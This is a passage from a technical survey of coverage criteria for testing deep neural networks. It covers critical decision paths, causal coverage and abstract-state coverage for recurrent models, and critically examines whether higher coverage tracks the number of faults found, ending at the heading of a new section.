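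A training set of 50,000 images yields 50,000 paths, and comparing every test with all of them would take a lot of computation. Xie and colleagues therefore group the training inputs by the class the network predicts for them, which is not always the correct class. They write each path as a list of ones and zeros, with an entry for every neuron in the network, and use k-means to divide the lists in each class into k clusters. They expect, for instance, that a network recognises yellow and brown cats in slightly different ways, and that the clusters will separate them.

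Neuron Path Coverage then merges the paths in each cluster into an abstract path. A neuron's weight is the share of the cluster's paths that contain it, and the abstract path keeps the neurons whose weight exceeds a threshold β. Suppose a cluster has four inputs, and their paths in one layer are {A, B}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, D}. A has weight 1, B has 0.75, and C and D have 0.25 each. The abstract path in this layer is {A, B} if β = 0.6 and {A} if β = 0.8.

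The decision graph is the collection of all abstract paths. With ten classes and four clusters per class, it contains 40 paths. Despite its name, it has no arrows and no points where one path branches from another.

### Two ways of counting

The structure-based criterion compares the test's own path with an abstract path, one layer at a time. It uses Jaccard similarity:

J = (number of neurons in both sets) / (number of neurons in at least one of the sets)

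The tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal buckets, and each bucket is a testing target. An input counts only towards the abstract paths of the class that the network predicts for it. With n classes, k clusters per class and L layers,

structure-based coverage = (buckets covered, over all abstract paths and layers) / (n × k × L × m)

For the abstract path {A, B} in a single layer with five buckets, three tests might give:

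| Test | Its path in this layer | Jaccard similarity | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B} | 2/2 = 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 2 | {A, C} | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 3 | {B, D} | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The suite covers two of the five buckets, or 40%. Test 3 adds no coverage, although its path shares no neuron with test 2's path. Jaccard similarity measures how far an input departs from the abstract path, but not in which direction.

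For each cluster of the predicted class, the activation-based criterion finds the training input whose path is most similar to the test's. It then measures the distance between the two inputs' activations in each layer, using only the neurons on the abstract path. The tester sets an upper bound U and divides the range from 0 to U into m buckets. If a test gives A and B the activations 3 and 1, and the training input gives them 2 and 1, the distance is 1. With U = 2 and five buckets, the test covers the bucket from 0.8 to 1.2. By the published definition, a distance above U falls into no bucket, so the inputs whose activations are furthest from the training data add no coverage in that layer.

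Xie and colleagues used 200 buckets and networks with ten classes. Each input covers one bucket per layer for every abstract path of its class, which is at most one two-thousandth of all targets, so a suite of 1,000 inputs can reach 50% coverage at best. Under the structure-based criterion, 100% coverage may be impossible for any suite. In a layer of ten neurons, for example, Jaccard similarity can take at most 32 values above zero, so at least 168 of the 200 buckets would stay empty.

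Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage should never fall when tests are added, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum that serves as a stopping point. Both path criteria meet the first two conditions because a covered bucket stays covered. Their maximum is 100% in theory, but testers cannot use an unreachable maximum to decide when to stop.

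### Masking the path and masking the rest

Xie and colleagues worked with five trained networks. SADL-1, which has five layers, classifies MNIST digits. SADL-2, which has twelve layers, and a version of VGG-16 both classify CIFAR-10 photographs. AlexNet is used to read house numbers from street photographs. A second VGG-16 classifies larger photographs from the first ten classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million images. The ImageNet network is 76.8% accurate, and the others are between 89% and 99% accurate.

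They then ran the check that was missing from the DeepImportance experiments. For every training input, they set the neurons on its critical decision path to zero and recorded whether the prediction changed. They repeated this with all the neurons outside the path. At the value of α that they chose for each network, the results were:

| Network | α | Width of path | Predictions changed by masking the path | Predictions changed by masking the rest |
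|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | 0.8 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| SADL-2 | 0.7 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 0.7 | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

Masking the path changed more than about 90% of predictions in every network. With ten equally common classes, 90% is roughly what would change if a network lost all its information and always gave the same answer. So masking the path specifically pushes the network away from the class it had chosen, which is good evidence that relevance propagation picks neurons that matter for the decision.

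The small effect of masking neurons outside the path is weaker evidence than it looks. Inactive neurons receive no relevance, so they all lie outside the path, and setting their outputs to zero changes nothing. Neurons with negative relevance also lie outside, and masking them removes evidence against the predicted class. A stricter test would mask an equal number of randomly chosen active neurons, but Xie and colleagues do not report one. They also used these masking tests to choose α, which biases the figures in the table in the method's favour, though they report similar trends on test data.

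The ImageNet network gives the least support to the idea that a small group of neurons carries the decision on a single input, because no value of α that Xie and colleagues tried isolates such a group. The path includes 41.1% of the neurons at α = 0.7, 65.9% at 0.9 and 98.8% at 1. Masking the neurons outside the path still changed between 12.5% and 13.9% of predictions for α from 0.7 to 0.9. The figure fell to 0.2% only at α = 1, when hardly any neurons were left to mask. Xie and colleagues summarise the effect of this masking as 0% to 3%, which doesn't match these results or the 12.1% for the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 at α = 0.7.

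They also split each path into fifths by relevance and masked one fifth at a time. The percentages of changed predictions were:

| Network | Most relevant fifth | Next fifth | Middle fifth | Next fifth | Least relevant fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | 99.1% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 79.7% | 49.0% |
| SADL-2 | 9.1% | 7.7% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 84.1% | 62.4% | 43.2% | 22.6% |
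| AlexNet | 100.0% | 99.5% | 78.7% | 42.9% | 16.0% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 73.2% | 27.0% | 15.1% | 9.9% | 6.2% |

The effect falls with relevance in every network, as it should. But in SADL-2, removing even the most relevant fifth of the path changed only 9.1% of predictions, whereas removing the whole path changed all of them. Xie and colleagues infer that all the neurons on SADL-2's paths are important. Redundancy seems a better explanation: any four fifths of the path are usually enough to produce the same prediction.

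Their results for abstract paths support this reading. With seven clusters per class and β = 0.9, the abstract paths of SADL-2 contained only 5.4% of its neurons, but masking the same abstract path for every input in a cluster changed 98.2% of predictions. The most relevant fifth of an individual path contains nearly as many neurons, about 4.2%, but masking it changed only a tenth as many predictions. In this network, neurons that recur on nearly every path in a cluster matter far more than neurons that score high on a single input, so a tester who ranks neurons by relevance alone could easily pick the wrong ones.

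In the other networks, masking the abstract paths at the chosen settings also changed most predictions, between 94.1% and 100%, while masking the rest of the neurons changed between 1.6% and 4.9%. However, a single abstract path per class, built without clustering at β = 0.6, did about as well, with ranges of 93.6% to 99.9% for the path and 1.7% to 4.9% for the rest. In the ImageNet network, one path per class at β = 0.9 contained only 17.7% of the neurons. Masking it changed 99.8% of predictions and masking the rest changed 1.7%, so merging the paths isolated a much smaller decisive group than the individual paths had. Clustering made a clear difference only at strict thresholds. In AlexNet at β = 0.9, masking a single path per class changed 50.9% of predictions, and masking seven paths per class changed 90.5%. The masking tests therefore confirm that the abstract paths contain important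 neurons, but they do not establish that a network has several distinct ways of reaching a decision within a class.

### Whether the clusters are different ways of deciding

Evidence on that point comes from the overlap between paths. Xie and colleagues averaged the Jaccard similarity over pairs of inputs:

| Network | Same class | Different classes | Same cluster | Same class, different clusters |
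|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 | 0.628 | 0.391 | 0.708 | 0.381 |
| SADL-2 | 0.486 | 0.232 | 0.524 | 0.260 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.671 | 0.320 | 0.703 | 0.316 |
| AlexNet | 0.478 | 0.300 | 0.524 | 0.298 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.549 | 0.322 | 0.546 | 0.331 |

Inputs of the same class clearly share more of their paths than inputs of different classes, but the overlap between classes is also considerable. The paths of different digits in SADL-1 have an average similarity of 0.391, while two random selections of 12.8% of a layer's neurons would have a similarity of about 0.07, so many neurons must be on the paths of several digits. The gap between same-class and different-class similarity shrinks as paths get wider. At α = 1 in the ImageNet network, similarity is 0.999 within a class and 0.979 between classes, because nearly every path contains nearly every neuron.

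According to the last column, two inputs of the same class but different clusters have about as little in common as two inputs of different classes. Xie and colleagues conclude that the clusters capture different decision logic. Their averages suggest, however, that the clusters are very unequal in size. The average for a class should lie between the averages for pairs in the same cluster and pairs in different clusters, and it moves toward the same-cluster average as more pairs share a cluster. For SADL-1, an average of 0.628 would require about three quarters of the pairs to share a cluster, but four clusters of equal size would put only a quarter of the pairs together. To reach three quarters, one cluster would have to hold roughly 87% of a class, leaving three small groups of unusual inputs.

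That assumes all the averages come from the same inputs. They may not, because the ImageNet average of 0.549 would then have to lie between 0.546 and 0.331, and it does not. If the clusters are this uneven, they are better described as one common way of deciding and a few exceptions than as four ways of deciding. The exceptions could still be useful to a tester. In the sample images that Xie and colleagues show for the digits 4 and 5 in SADL-1, the clusters look coherent. One contains fours that resemble nines, and another contains slightly slanted fives.

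### Suites with known numbers of errors

To test whether coverage changes with the number of errors, Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 test inputs and replaced 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of them with inputs that the network gets wrong. They used natural errors in one series and adversarial examples in another. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results. Unlike in the *DeepGauge* and DeepImportance experiments, all the suites were the same size, so extra inputs cannot explain an increase in coverage.

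Coverage under both path criteria usually rose with the share of errors. Importance-Driven Coverage rose less steadily, with irregular results for natural errors in AlexNet and for adversarial examples in SADL-2, AlexNet and the ImageNet network. The older criteria gave mixed results. Neuron coverage (at a threshold of 0.5) and k-multisection coverage rose with natural errors, but k-multisection coverage fell with adversarial examples in AlexNet and both versions of VGG-16. Xie and colleagues suspect it fell because the adversarial examples replaced ordinary inputs that had covered more of each neuron's normal range.

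The published curves show little about how much coverage rose. For each criterion, Xie and colleagues divided the changes in coverage by the gap between the largest and smallest change, so a rise from 30% to 30.1% could look the same as a rise from 30% to 40%. A steady curve is useful for ranking test suites, but a tiny rise could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between suites. The comparison with Importance-Driven Coverage also used only one setting (twelve neurons in the layer below the output) and a version of the method that Xie and colleagues had to rewrite for different software.

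The structure-based criterion also does little to detect confident mistakes that follow a familiar path. Xie and colleagues distinguish inputs that trigger unknown logic, whose paths resemble none of the abstract paths, from inputs that trigger incorrect logic, such as a dog whose path looks like a cat's. If the network classifies that dog as a cat, the criterion compares its path with the cat paths and finds a high similarity. Ordinary cats will usually have covered that bucket already, so the misclassified dog does not increase coverage. Coverage increases mainly when inputs have unfamiliar paths.

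### The spread of predictions over classes

A last experiment asked whether coverage is higher for suites whose predictions are spread more evenly over the classes. Xie and colleagues generated 48 suites for SADL-1 and between 167 and 171 for each of SADL-2, AlexNet and the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, at sizes of 100 and 500 inputs. They left out the ImageNet network because all its generated inputs landed in one class. The average correlations over the four networks were:

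| Criterion | 100 inputs | 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-based path coverage | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Activation-based path coverage | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Importance-Driven Coverage | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | −0.27 | 0.53 |

For the activation-based criterion, Xie and colleagues report averages of 0.601 and 0.893, but their results for the individual networks average 0.303 and 0.493. Correcting the averages changes the ranking. The activation-based criterion is then level with Importance-Driven Coverage with 100 inputs, and slightly behind k-multisection coverage, which involves no interpretation, with 500.

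The structure-based criterion still leads, but much of its correlation follows from how it works. Each target belongs to one predicted class, so a suite whose predictions all fall into a single class can cover at most 10% of the targets, while a suite of 500 inputs with evenly spread predictions can reach 25%. With 100 inputs, both kinds of suite are limited to 5%, which may partly explain why the correlation is weaker at that size. A tester who wants evenly spread predictions could count the predictions in each class directly, without extracting any paths.

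Measuring the coverage of 1,000 inputs took between 9 seconds (SADL-1) and 2 minutes (ImageNet) with the structure-based criterion, and between 1 and 13 seconds with Importance-Driven Coverage. These times exclude tracing a path for every training input, which the tester does once.

### How far the comparison with control flow holds

A program's paths are in its code before anyone runs it, and each run executes only the statements on one path. In a network, every neuron computes a value for every input. The neurons on the critical decision path are selected afterwards, and the selection depends on the tester's choice of α. An abstract path is even less like a program path, because it is a statistical summary of how the network processed a group of training inputs. A tester can find an untested branch in source code even if no input has ever reached it, as with the 32-bit number in *DeepXplore*,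 but behaviour that no training input triggers leaves no abstract path in the decision graph.

Inputs also match abstract paths only by degree. Guo and colleagues place Neuron Path Coverage in the same family as DeepPath, an earlier criterion that tracks sequences of neurons across layers and whether each neuron is on or off. A test covers a DeepPath target only by producing that exact sequence. Exact matching is closer to how programs behave. Xie and colleagues object that nobody knows what DeepPath's sequences mean, because they follow the network's wiring regardless of what contributes to the decision. Their own paths are more clearly linked to the decision, but inputs don't match them exactly.

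The buckets make this coverage different from path coverage in a program. If a program has 40 paths, 40 tests that each take a different path complete path coverage. Here, 40 tests that each perfectly match a different one of the 40 abstract paths cover at most 2% of the targets at 200 buckets. To raise coverage further, the tester must add inputs at every lower level of similarity to the abstract paths, and it is unclear why a similarity of 0.43 needs its own test when the suite already has one at 0.42.

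The name "path coverage" also overstates the criterion, which counts each layer's buckets separately. If two layers each have a "low" and a "high" bucket, one test that is high in both layers and another that is low in both cover all four buckets, so the suite does not need a test that is high in one layer and low in the other. Branch coverage falls short of path coverage in code in the same way. Relationships between layers influence how k-means groups the training inputs, but the tester leaves them out when counting targets.

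The toy network, which adds two numbers where it should compare each with 1, shows how a test suite can miss a fault. The network misclassifies (0.8, 0.8). At α = 0.7, the critical decision path of this input contains both hidden units, and so does the path of (2, 2), which the network classifies correctly. A suite that already includes (2, 2) therefore gains no structure-based coverage from (0.8, 0.8). The activation-based criterion does distinguish the two inputs. If the matching training input is (2, 2), then (0.8, 0.8) lies at a distance of 1.7 from it and covers a new bucket. But (3.2, 3.2), which the network classifies correctly, lies at the same distance on the other side and covers the same bucket, so a suite could cover that bucket without finding the fault.

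### Later uses of critical paths

Xie and colleagues measured the coverage of existing test suites, but later methods use critical paths to produce new tests. *DeepCNP* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) builds decision paths from the distribution of neuron outputs on the training data. It then alters existing inputs, called seeds, so that their paths align with other decision paths, and it chooses the seeds that are easiest to align with the target path. The method targets errors in the network's logic that structure-based coverage overlooks, such as following a cat's path for an input that still shows a dog.

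Liu and colleagues report that DeepCNP finds more defects than earlier methods and tests all of a model's decision logic, but "all" can only refer to the paths they extracted from the training data. Pushing an input towards the internal path of another class is close to constructing an adversarial example, and resembles Sun and colleagues' search for small changes that flip a neuron. A large number of defects may therefore reflect the strength of the search more than the value of the paths as test targets.

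Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, try to make the paths readable. Their method, NSGen, uses a captioning model to write a short description of each neuron from the images that activate it most strongly. For a given input, NSGen picks the neuron that contributes most in each of five or ten layers and joins their descriptions into a sentence. It then blurs, rotates or restyles the image and keeps the altered version if its sentence differs enough from the original's. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, NSGen produced 9,815 misclassified images, compared with 6,651 for NeuraL Coverage, a criterion based on how neuron outputs vary together. Across all the networks and datasets, NSGen's advantage over NeuraL Coverage ranged from 21.4% to 61.2%. Huang and colleagues did not include Neuron Path Coverage among their twelve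 baselines.

However, the comparison is flawed because the sentence for each image also names the class the network predicts. When an alteration changes the prediction, the sentence changes too, and the method becomes more likely to keep the image. The alterations are meant to preserve the picture's content, so a changed prediction is usually the fault the search is meant to find. Part of NSGen's lead may come from this direct signal rather than from the neuron descriptions.

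Critical paths can also be used for monitoring. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds paths with an evolutionary search and flags abnormal inputs by a vote across several paths, with better results than existing detectors. Matching by degree suits monitoring because a monitor only has to rank inputs by how unusual they are and does not need a finite list of targets.

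## Causal links and abstract states as targets

Critical decision paths record which neurons mattered for a decision, but not whether one neuron affects another or how a network's activations change over time. Two other abstractions represent these relations as test targets. One is a causal graph, in which arrows show which neurons affect which others, and tests must exercise the arrows. The other represents a network with memory as a machine with a finite number of states, and tests must reach the states and trigger the transitions between them.

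### Firing together and causing

Ji, in *CC* (2023), objects that earlier coverage criteria do not represent how one neuron influences the next. An example shows why activity alone can't reveal this. Suppose a neuron C in the first layer affects A in the second layer and B in the third. The weight from A to B is zero, so C reaches B through other neurons in the second layer. A tester runs 200 inputs and notes which neurons are on:

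| | A and B on | Only A on | Only B on | A and B off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C on (100 inputs) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| C off (100 inputs) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 inputs | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

A and B are correlated over all the inputs, but not once C is fixed. Over all the inputs, B is on 82% of the time when A is on and 18% of the time when A is off, which makes A appear to have a strong influence on B. But among the inputs with C on, B is on 90% of the time whether A is on (81 of 90) or off (9 of 10). Among those with C off, B is on 10% of the time whether A is on or off.

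Suppose neurons A and B vary together only because a third neuron, C, drives both. Sekhon's criterion has "A and B both on" as a target, and one input covers it. NeuraL Coverage, which builds on the correlations between neurons in a layer, would also respond to A and B varying together. A causal graph of this example has arrows from C to A and from C to B, but none from A to B.

Causal discovery algorithms automate this reasoning. A common type starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if its two variables become independent once some of the others are fixed. The data often don't determine the direction of the remaining links, but in a feedforward network the order of the layers does. Ji's published code uses causal-learn, a Python library of such algorithms.

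Guo and colleagues describe the resulting coverage as a comparison between a graph inferred from the activations that the test suite produces and a reference graph that stands for the true structure. The tester also examines which arrows the tests can falsify. Ji describes coverage as the extent to which a suite provides new causal relations. In both cases, the target is a relation between neurons, which a single input cannot cover.

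In the example, 162 of the 200 inputs turn all three neurons on or all three off. A suite with only those inputs could not disprove an arrow from A to B, because A would predict B exactly as well as C does. Only the other 38 inputs separate the three neurons. Sun and colleagues' sign-sign coverage needs only a pair of inputs per target, whereas causal discovery uses statistics over many inputs.

Because causal coverage relies on statistics, it can fall as a test suite grows. An arrow that an algorithm infers from 1,000 inputs can disappear when the tester adds another 1,000. Jahangirova, Yoo and Tonella (2026) criticise NeuraL Coverage for departing from the principle that coverage should never fall as a suite grows. Causal coverage meets this principle only if the tester keeps crediting a suite for relations it has already covered.

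### What causal discovery assumes

The table led to the right answer because the tester had recorded C. Without C, the algorithm would have only the bottom row and would link A to B. Causal discovery from observation therefore usually assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. It also assumes that real influences produce statistical dependence, which fails if C raises B by one route and lowers it by an equal amount by another. Finally, it needs enough inputs and an independence test that suits the data.

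Neural networks fit these assumptions badly. A neuron's activation is an exact function of the layer below, so if the tester records that whole layer and holds it fixed, the activation cannot vary and tests of independence no longer work. If the tester records only some of the neurons, the activation can still vary with the unrecorded ones, but any of those may be a hidden common cause. Ji acknowledges that standard causal inference faces both theoretical and practical obstacles in networks, and adds optimisations based on knowledge of how networks are built.

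A tester can also intervene on the network, which is impossible in many other fields that use causal discovery. Masking A in the example, by setting it to zero, would leave B unchanged and show that A does not affect B for that input. But masking only gives information about the network, and a coverage criterion has to measure the test suite. A causal link can exist in the network and still go unexercised because the tests never vary the neuron at its start.

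Ji evaluated causal coverage on real-world inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor inputs. A backdoor input carries a trigger, such as a small patch, that makes a tampered network give the answer an attacker chose. Ji reports that causal coverage outperformed earlier criteria in various settings with moderate overhead. Causal coverage is well suited to backdoor inputs because a trigger should work through influences that clean images don't use. As with DeepImportance, though, success with such inputs is weaker evidence about natural errors.

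Ji's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems*, warns that spurious relationships in the data can mislead methods based on correlation. Causal coverage addresses that problem, but an arrow in the causal graph shows only that one neuron affects another, not whether the effect is the right one. In the toy network that adds two numbers where it should compare each with 1, both hidden units affect the output. Tests that vary one number at a time, with the other at −1, reveal both arrows but miss the fault. The fault is in how the output combines the two units, which the graph does not show.

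### From hidden states to a grid

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a speech recording, one piece at a time, and carries a vector of activations from each step to the next. This vector is its hidden state. Starting from s_0 = 0, the network takes the next piece of input x_i and computes a new state and an output y_i:

(s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i)

An input's trace is the sequence of states it produces. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, point out that coverage is hard to calculate if a tester unrolls the network, giving each step its own layer, and then applies the criteria for feedforward networks. Recordings of different lengths would give networks with different numbers of layers.

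They build a small state machine instead. Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech 0.3.0, which they tested, has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the training states vary most, and the tester keeps the first k of them. Each state then has k coordinates. The tester divides each axis into m equal intervals between the lowest value lb and the highest value ub, so that interval i is

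[lb + i × (ub − lb)/m, lb + (i + 1) × (ub − lb)/m)

This gives a grid of m^k cells. All hidden states in the same cell count as one abstract state, and a step from one cell to another, or back into the same cell, is an abstract transition. The targets are the states and transitions that occur on the training data:

state coverage = (training states that the tests also visit) / (training states)

transition coverage = (training transitions that the tests also make) / (training transitions)

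Suppose k = 2 and both axes run from 0 to 4. Training consists of two sequences, with these traces:

- (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5), (3.5, 1.5)
- (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5), (1.5, 3.5)

A test has the trace (0.5, 0.5), (1.7, 1.7), (2.5, 0.5). Its coverage depends on the grid:

| Intervals per axis | Cells | Training states | Training transitions | State coverage | Transition coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
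| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/3 = 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 1/5 = 20% | 0/4 = 0% |
| 8 | 64 | 5 | 4 | 1/5 = 20% | 0/4 = 0% |

In two dimensions, doubling the number of intervals per dimension quadruples the number of cells. With eight intervals, two dimensions give 64 cells, three would give 512, and six would give 262,144. The test looks much like the training data on the coarsest grid and almost entirely new on the finer ones.

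Du and colleagues also count cells that training never reached. On the 16-cell grid, the test enters two such cells, both one step from a training state. Nine cells are at that distance, so the test's one-step boundary coverage is 2/9, or 22%.

The state machine also records frequencies. On the coarsest grid, four training steps start in the lower left cell. Two stay there and one goes to each neighbouring cell, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. *DeepCruiser* keeps separate probabilities for different kinds of input. *DeepStellar*, a 2019 successor by Du, Xie and colleagues, drops the inputs and uses a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It uses the frequencies to give more weight to either common or rare states and transitions.

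### What the fineness of the grid does to coverage

For *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues built three-dimensional grids from 20% of the speech recogniser's training data. They measured the state coverage of 100 recordings, then spent 12 hours generating more recordings. The generator changes a recording's speed, volume or background noise in ways that should leave the words intelligible. If the network still transcribes the changed recording well enough and enters a new state while processing it, the generator keeps that recording as a starting point for further changes.

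| Intervals per axis | Cells | Training states | Coverage of 100 recordings | Coverage after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the generator is more effective on finer grids, because coverage grew by 416.4% on the finest and only 65.5% on the coarsest. These percentages are relative to the starting coverage, which was very low on the finest grid. In percentage points, the four gains are 17.1, 20.4, 23.9 and 22.9, so the advantage of a finer grid is much smaller by that measure.

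Du and colleagues then made 10,000 altered versions of 100 recordings that the network had transcribed perfectly. Versions with more transcription errors tended to share fewer states with their originals. They therefore expect that raising coverage will expose errors. But an altered recording can take the network through different states from its original and still add no coverage, because another recording in the suite may already have covered those states. Heavier distortion could also cause both the difference in states and the errors.

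*DeepStellar* measured this relationship on 13 grids and found that finer grids are not always better. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1, an older version of the speech recogniser, the rank correlation between shared states and differences in the transcript was −0.54 with six dimensions and ten intervals, but only −0.06 with forty intervals. The forty-interval grid had 15.8 million training states, and two recordings probably share too few of them for the measure to distinguish small changes from large ones.

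Du and colleagues also used the similarity of traces to detect adversarial recordings. They measured success by the chance that the detector ranks an adversarial recording above an ordinary one. State similarity reached 89.3% with three dimensions and ten intervals, but 50.5% with forty intervals, no better than guessing. For a small recurrent classifier of MNIST digits, however, the best result against one of the attacks (96.6%) came from a grid with eighty intervals, so a grid that works well for one network may not work well for another.

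### Adversarial recordings and a fair control

In another *DeepStellar* experiment, Du and colleagues added 1,100 adversarial recordings to a suite of 100 ordinary ones. As a control, they added 1,100 slightly altered recordings instead. Each entry gives state coverage followed by transition coverage for DeepSpeech 0.1.1:

| Dimensions, intervals | 100 ordinary recordings | With altered recordings | With adversarial recordings |
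|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 | 67.9%, 23.5% | 74.5%, 37.9% | 74.1%, 44.0% |
| 6, 10 | 13.7%, 0.8% | 26.0%, 3.4% | 35.4%, 6.4% |
| 6, 20 | 1.7%, 0.1% | 7.2%, 0.4% | 13.9%, 0.4% |

The same 100 recordings thus cover 67.9%, 13.7% or 1.7% of the states, depending on the grid. On the coarsest grid, the harmless alterations raised state coverage slightly more than the attacks did. On the finer grids the attacks raised it more, and Du and colleagues suggest that this may be because the attacks caused transcription errors at a higher rate. The experiment on digit classifiers had no such control because it left out the harmlessly altered images, all of which had been classified correctly. On one classifier, state coverage rose from 54.6% to 81.8% when 10,000 adversarial images were added to 100 ordinary ones. As in *DeepGauge*, the larger suite could account for part of the increase.

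On the coarsest grid, the 100 ordinary recordings missed about a third of the states, but their coverage was 99.7% when each state was weighted by how often it was visited in training. Nearly all the missed states were therefore ones the network rarely entered during training. The network may well make errors in these states, but testing them shows little about how it handles everyday speech.

### More coverage, fewer failures

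Du and colleagues then used coverage to generate tests for two digit classifiers, MNIST-LSTM and MNIST-GRU, named after the kind of memory each uses. One version of the generator kept correctly classified images that reached new states, and another kept those that triggered new transitions. The comparison also included random testing and DeepTest, an earlier tool that uses neuron coverage on the unrolled network. Each method ran for six hours, and the results are averages over five runs.

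| Method | MNIST-LSTM: transition coverage | MNIST-LSTM: adversarial examples | MNIST-GRU: transition coverage | MNIST-GRU: adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State coverage | 53.4% | 87,596 | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| Transition coverage | 96.4% | 41,614 | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| Random testing | 73.9% | 2,219 | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| DeepTest | 26.2% | 300 | 21.3% | 244 |

State guidance and transition guidance both found more adversarial examples than random testing, which supports using abstract states to steer a search. But the results do not support using coverage to measure how many failures a test suite contains. Transition guidance reached far higher transition coverage than state guidance and about the same state coverage, yet it found only half as many adversarial examples. Random testing also reached higher transition coverage than state guidance, and on MNIST-LSTM it found about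 one fortieth as many adversarial examples as state guidance did.

### A dependence exercised or a region visited

An arrow in a causal graph is covered when the tests, taken together, provide evidence about whether one neuron affects another, while a single test can cover an abstract state by entering, at one step, a region that the network had also entered in training. Abstract states are therefore easier to use in a search, because the generator can check immediately whether a new recording adds coverage. With causal coverage, the tester has to infer the graph again from the enlarged suite.

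Uncovered states are also easier to follow up than uncovered causal links. Every target in state coverage comes from at least one training input, so a tester can play the recordings that visited an uncovered state and listen for something they share. On one grid, for example, the traces of "This book is about science" and "This book is about literature" had a state similarity of 0.71 and differed mainly towards the end. For an uncovered causal link, the tester knows the two neurons but has no example input, and must find inputs that vary the first neuron while its common causes with the second stay fixed.

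A region of the grid may still not correspond to anything that matters for the output. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which hidden states vary most, so it can discard a low-variance direction that affects which of two words the network outputs. A transition records that one state followed another, but not how much the old state and the new input each contributed. Guo and colleagues describe a 2025 criterion by Shi and colleagues that accounts for relevance in this kind of model. It turns the critical decision paths of a feedforward network into a Markov chain and measures how far the transition probabilities on the test data diverge from those on the training data.

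## Whether higher coverage means more faults found

In the *DeepStellar* experiments on digit classifiers, the search that reached the highest transition coverage found only half as many adversarial examples as a search that covered far fewer transitions. How much this counts against coverage depends on what coverage is supposed to do. Researchers defend their criteria with three different claims, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported the others:

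- Coverage rises when a tester adds errors to a suite.
- Coverage predicts how many distinct faults a suite finds.
- Raising coverage on purpose produces useful tests.

Each claim can be true while the others are false. Adding adversarial examples may raise coverage simply because altered pixels cause unusual activations, but coverage may still be useless for choosing between two suites of ordinary photographs. A search for higher coverage may find many failures just because it tries many altered images.

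### How suite size creates a correlation

Suppose a criterion has 64 targets, and each random input covers one of them, all equally likely. Suppose also that the network has a number of faults, each of which shows up on 1% of inputs, and that the faults have nothing to do with the targets. On average, random suites would then do as follows:

| Inputs in the suite | Coverage | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
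| 50 | 54.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 79.3% | 63.4% |
| 200 | 95.7% | 86.6% |

Coverage and the number of faults found are strongly related across these suites only because of suite size. The relationship would vanish among suites of the same size.

Coverage also depends on the size of the test suite in real networks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) measured neuron coverage on a network that generates images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage was 86.7% for 32,000 inputs, 82.9% for 16,000 inputs from only five classes, and 79.7% for 3,200 inputs from all ten. The five-class suite scored higher than the 3,200-input suite because it was five times as large.

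### Adding errors to a suite

Most of the early evidence for coverage criteria concerns adversarial examples. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this evidence does not carry over to natural errors. Coverage criteria divide the space of activations into many small regions. Adversarial examples occur throughout this space, but the available natural images occupy very little of it. A search that keeps entering new regions will therefore find adversarial examples almost anywhere, so finding them doesn't show that the regions are meaningful.

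*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* reports that studies comparing test suites with different rates of natural errors found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural images. They did find a positive correlation when the suites included adversarial examples.

Neuron boundary coverage, which counts activations outside the range seen in training, can rise without any new errors, as an experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows. They attacked the CIFAR-10 training images of a ResNet-50 with the Carlini and Wagner method, and the resulting 49,000 or so adversarial examples raised boundary coverage by 3.94 percentage points. The researchers then altered 1,000 test images with the same method but kept only alterations that left the network's answer unchanged. This much smaller set still raised boundary coverage by 3.33 points.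 Harmless alterations made with another attack added nothing, so the effect depends on the attack.

The best evidence that coverage rises with errors comes from Xie and colleagues' experiment on Neuron Path Coverage, because they replaced inputs instead of adding them and included natural errors. But they chose the share of errors in each suite, so the experiment doesn't show a tester with two unlabelled suites whether the one with higher coverage will expose more faults.

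### Counting distinct faults

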